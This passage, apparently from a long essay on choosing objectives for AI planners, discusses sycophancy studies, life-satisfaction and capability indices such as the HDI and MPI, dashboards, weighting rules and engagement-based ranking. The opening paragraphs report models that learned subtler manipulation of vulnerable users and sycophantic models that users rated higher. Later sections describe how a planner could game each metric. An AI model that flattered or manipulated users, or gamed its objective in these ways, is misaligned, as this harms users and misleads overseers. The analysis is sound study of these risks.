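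That last result is a serious problem for anyone who judges a system by its averages. A planner with an average satisfaction target could do the same by finding the people whose answers are easiest to influence. Filtering out the worst conversations during training helped in some cases, but in others the models learned subtler manipulation. The study's main weakness is that the researchers decided how the vulnerable users would respond. Real people may be harder to fool, or may give feedback too rarely for a model to learn from it.

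Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested the effect on people in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). They found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. Then they ran experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a sycophantic version became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

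So people preferred the version that was worse for their relationships, judging by what they said they intended to do next. The experiments measured intentions after a short exchange, and some participants may have been right about their conflicts. But a developer who trained on these ratings would have selected the sycophantic model.

In *Training Language Models to Be Warm and Empathetic Makes Them Less Reliable and More Sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five language models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Although they hadn't been trained to agree with users, they were also more likely to confirm a user's false belief, especially if the user sounded sad.

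*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, McCain and colleagues, examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs or values or lead them to act against their own judgement. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. The study couldn't follow users afterwards, so it measured potential harm rather than how their lives went, but it suggests that the pattern in Cheng's experiments also exists in ordinary use.

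### Approval and life satisfaction

These results only partly carry over to life satisfaction. Users give a thumbs-up to one answer, seconds after reading it. When people rate their lives, they may take into account months of consequences they couldn't have foreseen, such as a friend who stopped calling after an argument. Life satisfaction surveys also cover the friend, who has no say in the chatbot's rating.

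A minute of flattery will raise a person's reported life satisfaction much less than their approval. But both measures depend on the person's own judgement, and a system that talks to people every day could influence how they judge their lives as well as its answers. For example, it might convince a lonely user that he never needed friends.

Life satisfaction is also a poor training signal because single events barely affect it. The Treasury has little confidence in estimates of how much a small event, such as an extra trip to the cinema, changes it. Suppose an update to a chatbot changes its users' life satisfaction by 0.01 points, and their answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. A trial would need roughly 630,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the effect. A company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a trial, but it would have to wait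 months for each result, whereas it receives thumbs-up ratings every second.

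## Capability indices and dashboards as the objective

A planner that maximizes life satisfaction can raise its score by teaching people to expect less. Amartya Sen wanted a measure that would not change when people lowered their expectations, so he proposed looking at what people are able to do and be. The best-known index that draws on his idea, the Human Development Index, combines health, schooling and income, and doesn't depend on how people rate their own lives. But the designers of such an index have to decide how much a year of schooling is worth compared with a year of life, and a planner will act on that relative weight whether or not anyone intended it as a serious judgment.

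### Capabilities and achievements

Sen calls the things a person does or is, such as reading or being well fed, her *functionings*. Her capability is the range of combinations of functionings she could choose. For example, he compares someone who is fasting with someone who is starving. Neither eats, so they look alike on this functioning, but the person who is fasting could eat if she wanted to.

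Sen doesn't use income to measure how well off people are, because they need different amounts to do the same things. A man who uses a wheelchair may need a taxi where his neighbour takes the bus, and if the library has steps at the door, more money won't get him in. Sen has declined to fix a list of the capabilities that matter, which he leaves to public discussion. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum names ten in *Creating Capabilities* (2011), including bodily health and control over one's environment, and argues that governments owe everyone a minimum level of each.

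Capability indices record achievements instead of capabilities because statisticians can count the children who attend school but can't easily count those who could have attended. The best-known index is the Human Development Index (HDI) of the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025 technical notes* (2025) describe it as a summary of achievements and treat each part as a proxy for the matching capability. This is reasonable for monitoring, since most people who are able to read or to live past 40 do so.

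A planner could exploit the difference by requiring everyone to stay in school until 19. This would raise recorded schooling more reliably than offering free evening courses that half the public declines, although on Sen's view the courses may add more to people's capabilities. According to UNDP's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the HDI exists to make the expansion of human choices the test of development, but the requirement would raise the index by removing the choice to leave school earlier.

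### The HDI formula

The economist Mahbub ul Haq launched the HDI in 1990 with Sen's help. Sen later recalled that Haq wanted a single number as vulgar as national income, but one that better reflected the social side of life.

UNDP first puts each indicator on a scale from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a minimum and a maximum, which it calls goalposts. These are the goalposts in the 2025 notes:

| Indicator | Minimum | Maximum |
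|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy at birth | 20 years | 85 years |
| Expected years of schooling (for children starting school) | 0 | 18 |
| Mean years of schooling (adults of 25 and over) | 0 | 15 |
| Gross national income per head, in 2021 dollars | $100 | $75,000 |

The health index is the distance a country has covered between its two goalposts. The education index is the simple average of the two schooling scores. The income index uses logarithms, on the reasoning that each extra dollar expands capabilities by less than the one before. The HDI is then the geometric mean of the three:

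$$\text{HDI} = \left(\frac{L-20}{65}\times E\times\frac{\ln(y/100)}{\ln 750}\right)^{1/3},$$

where $L$ is life expectancy, $E$ the education index and $y$ income per head. UNDP works through the case of Benin, where life expectancy is 60.8 years, children can expect 10.4 years of schooling, adults have had 3.2 years and income is $3,806. The three indices are 0.628, 0.396 and 0.550, and the HDI is 0.515.

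Until 2010, UNDP calculated the Human Development Index as an ordinary average of scores for health, education and income, so the same gain in the income score always offset a given loss in the health score, however low health already was. With a geometric mean, a low score in one area reduces the overall score more, and a zero in any area makes the overall score zero. This gives a planner some reason to avoid lopsided development, but only across these three areas.

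### The price of a year of life

The formula implies a rate at which a planner should trade income for life expectancy. Adding a year of life multiplies the health index by $(L-19)/(L-20)$. To raise the HDI by the same amount through income, the planner has to multiply $\ln(y/100)$ by that factor too, so the extra income needed is

$$\Delta y = y\left[\left(\frac{y}{100}\right)^{1/(L-20)}-1\right].$$

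The table applies this to two invented countries and three real ones. The figures for Kuwait and Costa Rica come from UNDP's *Human Development Report 2025* (2025).

| Country | Life expectancy | Income per head | Extra income worth one year of life | As a share of income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor country | 60 | $2,000 | $155 | 8% |
| Benin | 60.8 | $3,806 | $355 | 9% |
| Costa Rica | 80.8 | $23,417 | $2,200 | 9% |
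| Kuwait | 80.4 | $56,612 | $6,300 | 11% |
| Rich country | 82 | $60,000 | $6,500 | 11% |

People in Kuwait and Costa Rica live about equally long, but in the HDI an extra year of life is worth nearly three times as many dollars of income in Kuwait as in Costa Rica. Although Costa Rica is ahead on both measures of schooling, Kuwait ranks ten places higher because of its income.

Martin Ravallion, then an economist at the World Bank, drew attention to these prices in *Troubling Tradeoffs in the Human Development Index* (2012). He calculated that in Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the 2010 index, a year of life was worth 51 cents. He worried that a poor country could let its health system collapse and still raise its HDI with a little economic growth. Under the current formula, if income in the poor country in the table grows by 3 per cent a year for five years, life expectancy can fall by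 almost two years before the HDI drops.

These prices are easy to misread, though, because they are amounts of extra income per person per year. Over a 60-year life, $155 a year comes to about $9,300, or more than four and a half years' income, in return for one more year of life. That isn't obviously too low, since Jones and Klenow's figure of $6 million for the remaining life of a 40-year-old American works out at about three years' GDP per head for each year of life. Zimbabwe's 51 cents a year, however, comes to only about $24 over a lifetime.

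The price depends heavily on the lower goalposts, which should bother someone choosing an objective. The upper goalposts cancel out of the calculation and matter only as ceilings. In 2010 the minimum income was $163, just below Zimbabwe's $176. With today's minimum of $100, the price of a year of life there would have been about $3.70, seven times what it was. UNDP sets the minimum low because official figures for very poor economies miss a lot of subsistence production. That is a sensible reason, but it has nothing to do with the value of staying alive. If UNDP raised the minimum life expectancy from 20 to 30, the price in the poor country would rise from $155 to $210.

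Jeni Klugman, Francisco Rodríguez and Hyung-Jin Choi, who had worked on the 2010 revision, defended it in *The HDI 2010: New Controversies, Old Critiques* (2011) by arguing that the HDI is an index of capabilities and not a welfare function, so its trade-offs do not put a price on life. This defense is fair when people use the index to describe countries, but it fails once officials tell a planner to maximize the index, because the planner will then act on those trade-offs.

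### What a planner would do with the HDI

Schooling is where the planner would probably look first. In Benin, one more expected year of schooling raises the HDI as much as $1,100 of extra income per head, a rise of 29 per cent, or as much as nearly three more years of life. Ravallion considered the index's valuation of schooling unreasonably high, and many times greater than the economic return. (Economists usually estimate that an extra year of school raises a person's earnings by around 10 per cent.)

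A planner can also raise the schooling figure quickly. Expected years of schooling depend on how many children of each age are enrolled today, so adding a compulsory year raises the figure almost at once. Average years of schooling among adults take decades to change. Since UNDP lets a gain in one measure fully offset a shortfall in the other, a planner with a five-year horizon would put nearly all its effort into enrolment.

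Children can be enrolled in school without learning much. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2018* described tests in which three-quarters of third-grade pupils in Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could not understand a simple sentence about a dog's name. UNESCO, which compiles enrolment data, cautions that expected years of schooling may differ from the number of grades children complete, because some children repeat a grade. A planner could therefore raise a country's HDI by making more pupils repeat grades.

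A small change can move a country across a threshold. Rediff's *India Breaks Into High Human Development League For First Time* (2026) reports that India's HDI rose from 0.699 to 0.700 in 2025, moving it from UNDP's medium category to the high category. Nothing suggests that anybody aimed at the threshold. With the goalposts above, a gain of 0.001 at India's level requires about five more weeks of expected schooling, less than three more months of life expectancy, or 2 per cent more income. A government that wanted the higher category would find the extra schooling easiest to deliver.

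All the indicators are national totals or averages, so a planner has no reason to care who gains. The Inequality-adjusted HDI partly repairs this by multiplying each index by $1-A$, where

$$A = 1-\frac{\text{geometric mean}}{\text{arithmetic mean}}$$

across the population. If one person earns $2,000 and another $18,000, the arithmetic mean is $10,000 and the geometric mean is $6,000. $A$ is then 0.4, and the income index falls by 40 per cent. According to Rediff, the adjustment takes India from 0.700 to 0.490. This would be a much better objective than the plain HDI, but it looks at health, schooling and income separately. A country gets the same score whether the people who die young are also the poorest and least schooled or are different people altogether, as UNDP acknowledges.

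The ceilings matter more in rich countries. Nine countries had incomes above $75,000 per person in 2023, and income beyond that point adds nothing to the index. A planner maximizing the index in Norway or Singapore could therefore spend all of the excess on a few more weeks of life expectancy without lowering its score on income.

The HDI also omits safety, political freedom and the natural environment, among other things. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026* (2026) introduces an index of countries' relationship with nature. Countries with low HDIs average 0.62 on this index, and those with very high HDIs average 0.61. These are only group averages, but they suggest that a planner could raise a country's HDI substantially without improving its relationship with nature.

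### Counting the poor

A poverty index can record several hardships in the same person's life. Sabina Alkire and James Foster set out the usual method in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement* (2011), and UNDP and the Oxford Poverty and Human Development Initiative use it for their global Multidimensional Poverty Index (MPI).

The MPI has ten indicators. Nutrition, child mortality, years of schooling and school attendance each have a weight of 1/6. Cooking fuel, sanitation, drinking water, electricity, housing and assets each have a weight of 1/18. A person's deprivation score $c_i$ is the sum of the weights of the indicators on which her household falls short, and she counts as poor if it is at least 1/3. If $q$ of $n$ people are poor, then

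$$\text{MPI} = H\times A = \frac{q}{n}\times\frac{1}{q}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{poor}} c_i .$$

$H$ is the share of people who are poor, and $A$ (not the inequality measure above) is the average intensity of their poverty. If 20 people in a village of 100 are poor and their scores average one half, the MPI is 0.10.

The index seems to work as a monitor, and it can show poverty getting worse. UNDP's *2026 Global Multidimensional Poverty Index* (2026) counts 1.2 billion poor people in 108 countries, 18.9 per cent of their population. UNDP's *Global Multidimensional Poverty Rises for First Time Since 2010* (2026) reports that the count rose by 51.5 million from the previous update, the first rise since the index began in 2010.

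A planner would favor people close to the cutoff. A woman who lacks all six household items but is well nourished and went to school has a score of 6/18, exactly at the cutoff. If the planner connects her home to the electricity grid, her score falls to 5/18, she stops counting as poor, and the whole 6/18 disappears from the sum. The same connection for a man with a score of 15/18 lowers the sum by only 1/18. Connecting the woman therefore lowers the sum six times as much, though the man is far worse off.

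Multiplying by intensity does help. If the planner's objective were only the share of people who are poor, connecting the man would be worth nothing. A planner with a large enough budget would also get to him eventually, but with a small budget it would spend it on people just below the line.

The thresholds for single indicators have the same effect. A household stops counting as deprived in years of schooling once one member has completed six years. The cheapest way to meet that threshold is to get one child in each family through sixth grade and then stop.

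### The Doing Business index

Governments have rarely treated the HDI as a target, so there is little evidence of how it behaves as one. They did work hard to improve their standing in the World Bank's *Doing Business* index, which ranked countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. That index measured regulation rather than welfare, but like the HDI it was a composite with equal weights.

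The Bank scored each country on measures such as the number of days needed to register a business, mostly by asking local lawyers and accountants about an imaginary standard company. In *The Power of Ranking* (2019), Doshi, Kelley and Simmons found that governments responded to being publicly ranked and that some reorganized their bureaucracies to rank higher. India made reaching the top 50 a national goal. It rose from 142nd in the report published in 2014 to 63rd in the one published in 2019.

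For India, the Bank collected data only in Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform could raise the score without reaching anyone outside those cities. In 2018, Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development recalculated India's earlier rise with a constant method and concluded that changes in the Bank's methodology explained most of it.

*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the index with surveys in which firms reported how long they had waited for permits and licences. The official times were a poor guide to firms' experience. Where rules were strict and enforcement weak, some firms waited for months while others made a deal and got a permit in days. A government could therefore shorten the legal procedure and rise in the ranking while changing very little for most firms.

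The index also did not measure the benefits regulation is meant to provide. It scored lower business taxes as an improvement, at least down to a certain level, without accounting for what the taxes funded. For several years it also scored countries higher if firms could dismiss workers easily, until the Bank dropped that component from the ranking after criticism.

The Bank suspended the report in 2020 because of data irregularities. In 2021, an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that the Bank's own staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior management, while the Bank was asking its member governments, including China, for more capital. The changes moved China from 85th to 78th. The investigators also found improper changes in the 2020 edition, including to Saudi Arabia's figures. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive in 2017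 and had since become head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her own role, and the IMF's board kept her in her post. The Bank ended *Doing Business* in September 2021.

Some of the reforms were probably worth having, since few people benefit when registering a company takes three months. But the index came under pressure both from governments, which changed the rules the Bank asked about, and from the Bank itself, which had its own reasons to please them. A statistical office that reports to the same ministry as the planner would be in a similar position. The Bank's replacement, *Business Ready*, surveys firms as well as experts, so governments gain less by changing only the law.

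### Dashboards

A *dashboard* presents indicators side by side without combining them. In May 2026 the UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, an independent group that the Secretary-General had appointed, proposed a dashboard of 31 indicators in *Counting What Counts* (2026). Close to half of them come from the Sustainable Development Goals, the targets that UN members adopted in 2015. Of the 31, five cover peace, human rights and respect for the planet, 14 cover current wellbeing, six cover equity, and six cover the resources that future wellbeing depends on.

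Several of the group's choices would prevent gaming that works on the HDI. The group measures education by the share of children who reach a minimum standard in reading and mathematics, so a planner cannot raise the score by adding a year of school in which children learn nothing. It uses healthy life expectancy instead of life expectancy, and household disposable income instead of national income.

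Other indicators would be risky as objectives. One is the proportion of time people spend on unpaid domestic and care work. It measures a neglected burden, but a planner told to lower it could get parents to spend less time with their children. Another is the share of young people not in education, employment or training, which a planner could lower by enrolling them in worthless courses.

Many of the figures are also old. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP reports that several indicators lag by two to four years. As of early 2026, the latest figures for fine particles in city air were for 2019. Only 46 per cent of countries have data on unpaid work, and those countries collect it once every five years on average. If officials judge a planner over five years, a good whose indicator is not updated in that time is no safer than a good left off the list.

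Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes 59 measures of national wellbeing every year and seven headline measures every quarter. In September 2026 some of the headline measures had improved and others had worsened, according to the ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). GDP per head and the share of energy from low-carbon sources had risen, and fewer people reported low life satisfaction than five years earlier, during the pandemic. But people's reports of their own health had worsened, and the proportion of young people out of work and education had risen. About one person in four trusted the government, which was little changed.

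A reader can take all this in and form a view about whether Britain is better off, but a planner choosing between two budgets needs a definite rule. It could accept only policies that improve some indicators and worsen none. If a policy were equally likely to improve or worsen each of 31 indicators, independently, the chance that it worsened none would be about one in two billion. Real indicators tend to move together, which improves the odds, but the planner would still reject nearly every policy.

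Once the planner accepts losses on some indicators to improve others, it is trading them off, and anyone who studies enough of its choices could work out the rates. If officials don't supply a rule for these trade-offs, the planner will use one from another source, perhaps the habits of the people who rated its answers in training. Even a seemingly neutral rule, such as counting how many indicators improve, lets six tiny gains outweigh five disasters, and an office could double the weight of crime by splitting it into burglary and assault.

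The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP recognizes that a dashboard can't settle whether a country is better off overall, and recommends developing a few headline figures to go with it. Its members did not agree on which. One option they describe is household income adjusted for inequality, with a bonus for countries more equal than a fixed reference level and a penalty for less equal ones. In a simple version, the adjusted figure is

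$$y\times\frac{1-G}{1-G_0},$$

where $G$ is the Gini index (0 when everyone has the same income, 1 when one person has everything) and $G_0$ is the reference level. If $G_0$ is 0.36, a planner would accept a rise in inequality from 0.36 to 0.40 in return for 7 per cent more income. With a measure such as the income share of the richest 1 per cent, it would accept quite different bargains.

The other option starts from the same figure and reduces it when health, environmental quality or other outcomes fall short of a benchmark such as the median. As described, it does not reward exceeding the benchmark. A planner in a country with excellent hospitals could let them decline to the median without reducing the final figure.

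### Choosing the weights

The simplest way to set the rates openly is to use equal weights. The UN group calls the HDI's equal weights transparent but "essentially arbitrary", because nothing in theory or evidence makes one unit of health on the index's scale equal to one unit of education. The weights also aren't equal in any deep sense, because the rates they produce depend on where somebody set the goalpost for zero.

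Benjamin, Heffetz, Kimball and Szembrot (2014) took the weights from people's own priorities in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*. They compiled a list of 136 aspects of wellbeing and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between pairs of options that differed in several aspects at once, such as slightly better health in one and slightly more freedom in the other. From the choices they estimated the weight $w_j$ of each aspect. The change in a person's wellbeing is then approximately

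$$\Delta W \approx \sum_j w_j\,\Delta a_j,$$

where $\Delta a_j$ is the change in her own rating of aspect $j$. Happiness and life satisfaction got high weights, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom.

Weights based on people's survey choices have a much better claim to reflect what people care about than equal weights do. They also address the complaint that the life-satisfaction question gives the wrong weight to income and to other people. As part of an objective, they may not hold for large changes, because people chose between small changes from their current situation. A person with plenty of privacy may gladly give some up for more safety, but a planner that keeps making the trade at the same rate will continue long after she would have refused. Someone therefore has to repeat the survey as conditions change. The choices were also hypothetical,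 and the weighted sum counts some things twice if aspects overlap, as happiness and life satisfaction probably do.

Minimum levels are closer to Nussbaum's approach. The planner may maximize whatever it likes as long as no indicator falls below its minimum. Suppose income, health and safety all stand at 60 on a scale to 100, and a planner is considering three policies:

| Policy | Income | Health | Safety | Equal weights | Preference weights |
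|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | 90 | 60 | 40 | 63.3 | 60.0 |
| Health drive | 66 | 66 | 55 | 62.3 | 62.7 |
| Gradual | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62.0 | 62.0 |

The preference weights here are 20 per cent for income, 50 for health and 30 for safety. The planner chooses fast growth with equal weights and the health drive with preference weights. If no indicator may fall below 58, only the gradual policy qualifies. All three rules use the same data, and the data can't show which rule is right.

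People who disagree about weights may still agree on minimum levels. A council might never agree on how much safety a percentage point of growth is worth, yet agree that the murder rate must not double. But a minimum doesn't prevent declines above it, so a planner will readily let a safety score fall from 62 to 58 if both are above the minimum. Officials also have a strong incentive to report figures that stay within the limit, and China's ceilings on accidental deaths produced suspicious figures right around the ceilings. Where several indicators are already below their minimums, as in a poor country, the planner again needs weights to decide which to fix first.

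Setting a minimum level for each basic good and using preference weights above it looks like the most defensible choice. The minimums stop a planner from trading away a basic good entirely, and the weights base the remaining tradeoffs on people's own priorities.

### What a longer list repairs

Adding a good to the objective stops the planner from ignoring losses of it. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example of a content recommender with four goods, each addition raises welfare, even while the list is incomplete. Welfare ends at 10 when the system maximizes only one good, 14.1 with two, 17.3 with three and 20 with all four.

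The result depends on the omitted good having a tolerable worst level. The theorem on omitted goods applies to a list of 31 items as well as to a list of three, so in judging a long list, the number of missing goods matters less than how bad the worst of them could get.

A longer list of indicators also gives a planner more figures to tamper with. At least eight of the UN's 31 indicators depend on what people tell interviewers about their feelings or experiences, including loneliness and trust in strangers. But faking a broad improvement is harder than faking one number, because the figures have to stay consistent with each other. If reported loneliness drops sharply while trust, health and life satisfaction stay flat, an auditor has reason to check the loneliness survey.

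The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP concedes that violations such as torture and forced disappearances "cannot be meaningfully reduced to metrics", and wants legal commitments and institutional safeguards alongside the numbers. Even if torture could be counted accurately, including it in a weighted sum would mean that enough extra income could offset it. Rights of this kind therefore have to be fixed limits on what a planner may do, separate from the score it maximizes.

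## People's choices as the objective

Someone has to decide which goods go into an index and how much each one counts, but a planner that goes by people's choices can leave both decisions to the people affected. If a family pays for music lessons instead of a holiday, the planner infers that the lessons are worth more to them, and it adds up such inferences across the population. Online platforms already train their ranking systems on what users click and watch, so automated systems have optimized this kind of objective more heavily than GDP, life satisfaction or any index.

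### From choices to a welfare measure

Economists in the 1930s explained purchases by utility, which nobody could observe. In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), Paul Samuelson proposed building the theory on the purchases alone. Suppose a shopper buys basket $x$ at prices $p$ when she could have afforded a different basket, $y$. In the phrase Samuelson later introduced, she has revealed a preference for $x$. To be consistent, she should buy $y$ at some other prices $p'$ only if she can't afford $x$ there:

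$$p\cdot x \ge p\cdot y \;\Rightarrow\; p'\cdot x > p'\cdot y.$$

Later economists extended this to longer chains of purchases and showed that a shopper whose choices never form a cycle behaves exactly as if she were maximizing some utility function. Someone who buys cigarettes every day passes this test whether or not she wishes she could stop. Treating the function as a measure of how well her life is going requires a further assumption, which we can't get from her purchases.

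Economists turn choices into numbers using *willingness to pay*, the most a person would pay for something. *Consumer surplus* is willingness to pay minus the price. If three people would pay £10, £7 and £4 for a swim and the ticket costs £4, their surplus is £6, £3 and £0, or £9 in total. For something people already have, economists can ask for the smallest payment they would accept to give it up. Researchers used this method to value Facebook at $48 a month, which GDP leaves out. Where something has no market, analysts infer its value from other choices, for example by valuing quiet at how much more people pay for a house on a quiet street.

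### The case for going by choices

People know things about their own lives that no planner does. A parent may know that her son needs a drum kit more than a tutor, and a planner can see that from what she buys without having to ask. There is also a moral argument that adults are entitled to run their own lives, and that a planner should override them only if it has good evidence that it knows better.

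Choices also have practical advantages over the other candidates. The data arrive within seconds, and choosing means giving something up, so a campaign that encourages people to "look on the bright side" in surveys wouldn't get them to pay more for a bus pass.

I'd expect all this to work well for bread, haircuts and bus routes.

People's choices are a reasonable objective when they buy a product often, soon notice if it is bad, and mostly affect only themselves by buying it. Choices become a less reliable objective when any of these conditions fails.

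### Where choices and welfare come apart

**Self-control.** In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) paid some people to use their phones less and let some set limits on their own future screen time. Many people chose limits that restricted their use, which they would have had no reason to do if they were already using their phones as much as they wanted. The researchers fitted a model to the results and attribute 31 per cent of social media use to self-control problems. A planner that treats use as a measure of preference would count all of that use as a benefit.

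**Missing information.** In *Choose to Lose* (2017), Bhargava, Loewenstein and Sydnor examined the health insurance choices of 23,894 employees at an American firm. The plans differed only in how employees paid. Nearly every plan with a low deductible (the amount the patient pays before the insurer does) cost more than an otherwise identical plan with a higher deductible, whatever happened to the employee's health. Most employees still chose such a plan, and the extra cost came to 24 per cent of their premiums. Unusual tastes don't explain this choice, because the cover was the same.

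**Income.** Suppose a planner can put a park next to 100 rich households that would each pay £500 for it, or next to 300 poor ones that would each pay £100. Total willingness to pay is higher in the rich area, at £50,000 against £30,000. If the rich households earn five times as much and an extra pound is worth a fifth as much to them, weighting for this reduces their total to £10,000, and the poor area comes out ahead. Economists know how to make this correction, but they can't get the weights from the households' choices.

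**Other people.** A driver's purchase of fuel reflects what the trip is worth to her, but not how the fumes affect people nearby. Some products also make life worse for anyone who goes without them.

### Counting only the choices that agree

Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to keep choice as the standard without pretending that people are consistent. In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), they separate the options a person faces from the conditions in which she chooses, such as which option is the default, or whether she decides today or a week ahead. Option $x$ counts as better than $y$ only if she never picks $y$, under any conditions, when $x$ is available:

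$$x\,P^*\,y \iff y\notin C(X,d)\ \text{ for every } (X,d) \text{ with } x,y\in X,$$

where $X$ is the set of options, $d$ the conditions and $C$ what she picks. They show that this ranking never goes round in a circle, even if her choices do.

Suppose a woman would pay £5 in the evening to have a video app blocked the next day, but in the morning would pay £2 to keep it. The method ranks neither blocking the app nor leaving it open above the other. Blocking it and giving her £3 would be a clear improvement over leaving it open, because she would accept that at either time of day. So would leaving it open and giving her £6, compared with blocking it without payment. If she received less than £2 for blocking or less than £5 for leaving it open, the method would still rank neither option above the other.

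Withholding judgment in this way is honest, but it leaves a planner with many undecided cases, and studying people in more settings can only add conflicts. The method also can't detect a mistake that people make in every setting. Bernheim and Rangel allow an analyst to discard a choice if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. This would deal with the insurance plans, but someone then has to decide what counts as misunderstanding.

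A planner adds another difficulty because it may control the settings in which people choose. If it redesigns the app so that nobody can block it the evening before, the evening choices disappear from the data. The remaining choices all favor the app, so it looks clearly beneficial.

### Paying people to leave Facebook

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) compared people's choices with what happened to them afterwards. The study asked 2,743 American Facebook users how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. The median was about $100 and the mean about $180. Multiplying the mean by 172 million American users gives a consumer surplus of about $31 billion for the four weeks.

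They then randomly chose some of the people who had asked for less than $102 and paid them to leave Facebook. Those who left gained about an hour a day, and spent some of it watching television alone and some with family and friends. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarized. Their subjective wellbeing rose by about 0.09 standard deviations on a combined index. After the experiment ended, they used Facebook less than the control group, and the price they wanted for staying off it had fallen by up to 14 per cent.

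So people demanded a good deal of money to leave Facebook, even though leaving made them feel slightly better on average. Allcott and colleagues conclude that the usual measures may overstate consumer surplus. But most of the valuation remained even after the drop, and people care about more than feeling better. Someone who uses Facebook to follow an election may have been right to ask for payment. The participants also knew that they had left, which may have affected how they described their mood.

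### A worked example: TikTok and Instagram

That experiment held everybody else's behavior fixed. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students what they would want if other students left as well. The main samples contained 371 TikTok users and 235 Instagram users. The *American Economic Review* published the study in 2025, but the figures here come from the November 2024 version.

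Each user answered a series of yes-or-no offers under three scenarios. The students knew that a computer would draw the actual payment at random, and that anyone selected would receive the drawn amount if it was above the price they had accepted. That gives people a reason to be truthful, because asking for more can lose them a deal they would have liked and can't raise what they get. These were the average payments they required for four weeks, with a minus sign where they were willing to pay:

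| Scenario | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Only the user leaves | $55 | $47 |
| The user leaves after other students have been asked to leave for pay | $39 | $37 |
| All participating students leave, including the user | −$24 | −$6 |

Let $u(1,X)$ be what a user gets from the platform when a share $X$ of other people use it, and $u(0,X)$ what she gets from staying off it. The platforms are free, so the standard measure is

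$$\text{consumer surplus} = u(1,X)-u(0,X),$$

and for the average TikTok user it is $55. But the question of whether TikTok is good for her calls for a comparison with a world where nobody has it. If that world counts as zero, the answer is just $u(1,X)$, which is −$24. It follows that $u(0,X)$ is −$79. Using TikTok is mildly bad for her and being the only one without it is much worse, so she keeps using it.

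A planner would record a gain of $55,000 for 1,000 such users, but the users report a loss of $24,000. Students who didn't use TikTok would have paid $65 on average to have the others leave it. The standard measure counts their loss as zero because they don't use the app.

Suppose the planner is told to raise consumer surplus, and it gets every student society to announce its events only on TikTok. This makes being off TikTok $20 worse without making being on it any better. Measured surplus rises from $55 to $75 per user, but nobody has gained anything. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that companies have the same incentive to make things worse for non-users, and give the example of the green bubbles that mark messages from Android phones on an iPhone.

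Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users were willing to take part, and those who refused probably like the platforms more. Even among the refusers, 39 per cent said they would prefer a world without Instagram. The mass deactivation depended on recruiting two-thirds of a university's students, which never happened, and participants in the Instagram survey put the chance of reaching that target at about 45 per cent. The scales also differed, since only the third question allowed negative answers. When the researchers assumed the lowest possible value for everyone who had asked for no payment to leave by themselves, the first row was still $38 and $19, well above the third row.

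The result is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave, compared with 46 per cent of Instagram users, and the median Instagram user still put a positive value of $10 on the platform. Yet only 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without it, perhaps because some would like a month off with their classmates but don't want the platform gone for good. In a check that applied the same procedure to map apps, people wanted payment even when everyone would lose them, so the questions don't automatically produce negative answers.

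An easy fix is unlikely. Users still wanted to be paid around $40 to leave after others had been asked to (second row of the table), so if most students quit, many would be tempted to go back.

### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies rank posts by *engagement*, such as clicks, replies and viewing time, in effect treating a user's behaviour as her preference. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked the user questions about each tweet, including whether she wanted to see more like it.

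Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than chronological ones overall (by 0.06 standard deviations), but rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24), and they left readers feeling worse about that side. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so behaviour suggested a much clearer success than users' own ratings did.

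Milli and colleagues also built a timeline from the tweets each user said they wanted. It was less angry and less partisan, but almost entirely because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Asking people what they want removes some of the errors in what they do, but a person may sincerely want to read abuse of her opponents. (There were only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, half of them picked for engagement, so a real platform might find better ones.)

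Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, show how a platform could go wrong even if it cared about nothing except its users. They compare it to a party host who sees an empty bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away. In their model each user has an impulsive side and a reflective side:

1. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective side and costs $W$, the value of doing something else.
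2. After each item, the reflective side has had enough with probability $1-q$, and gets nothing from any further item.
3. With probability $p$ an item hooks the impulsive side, and the user goes on to the next one automatically.

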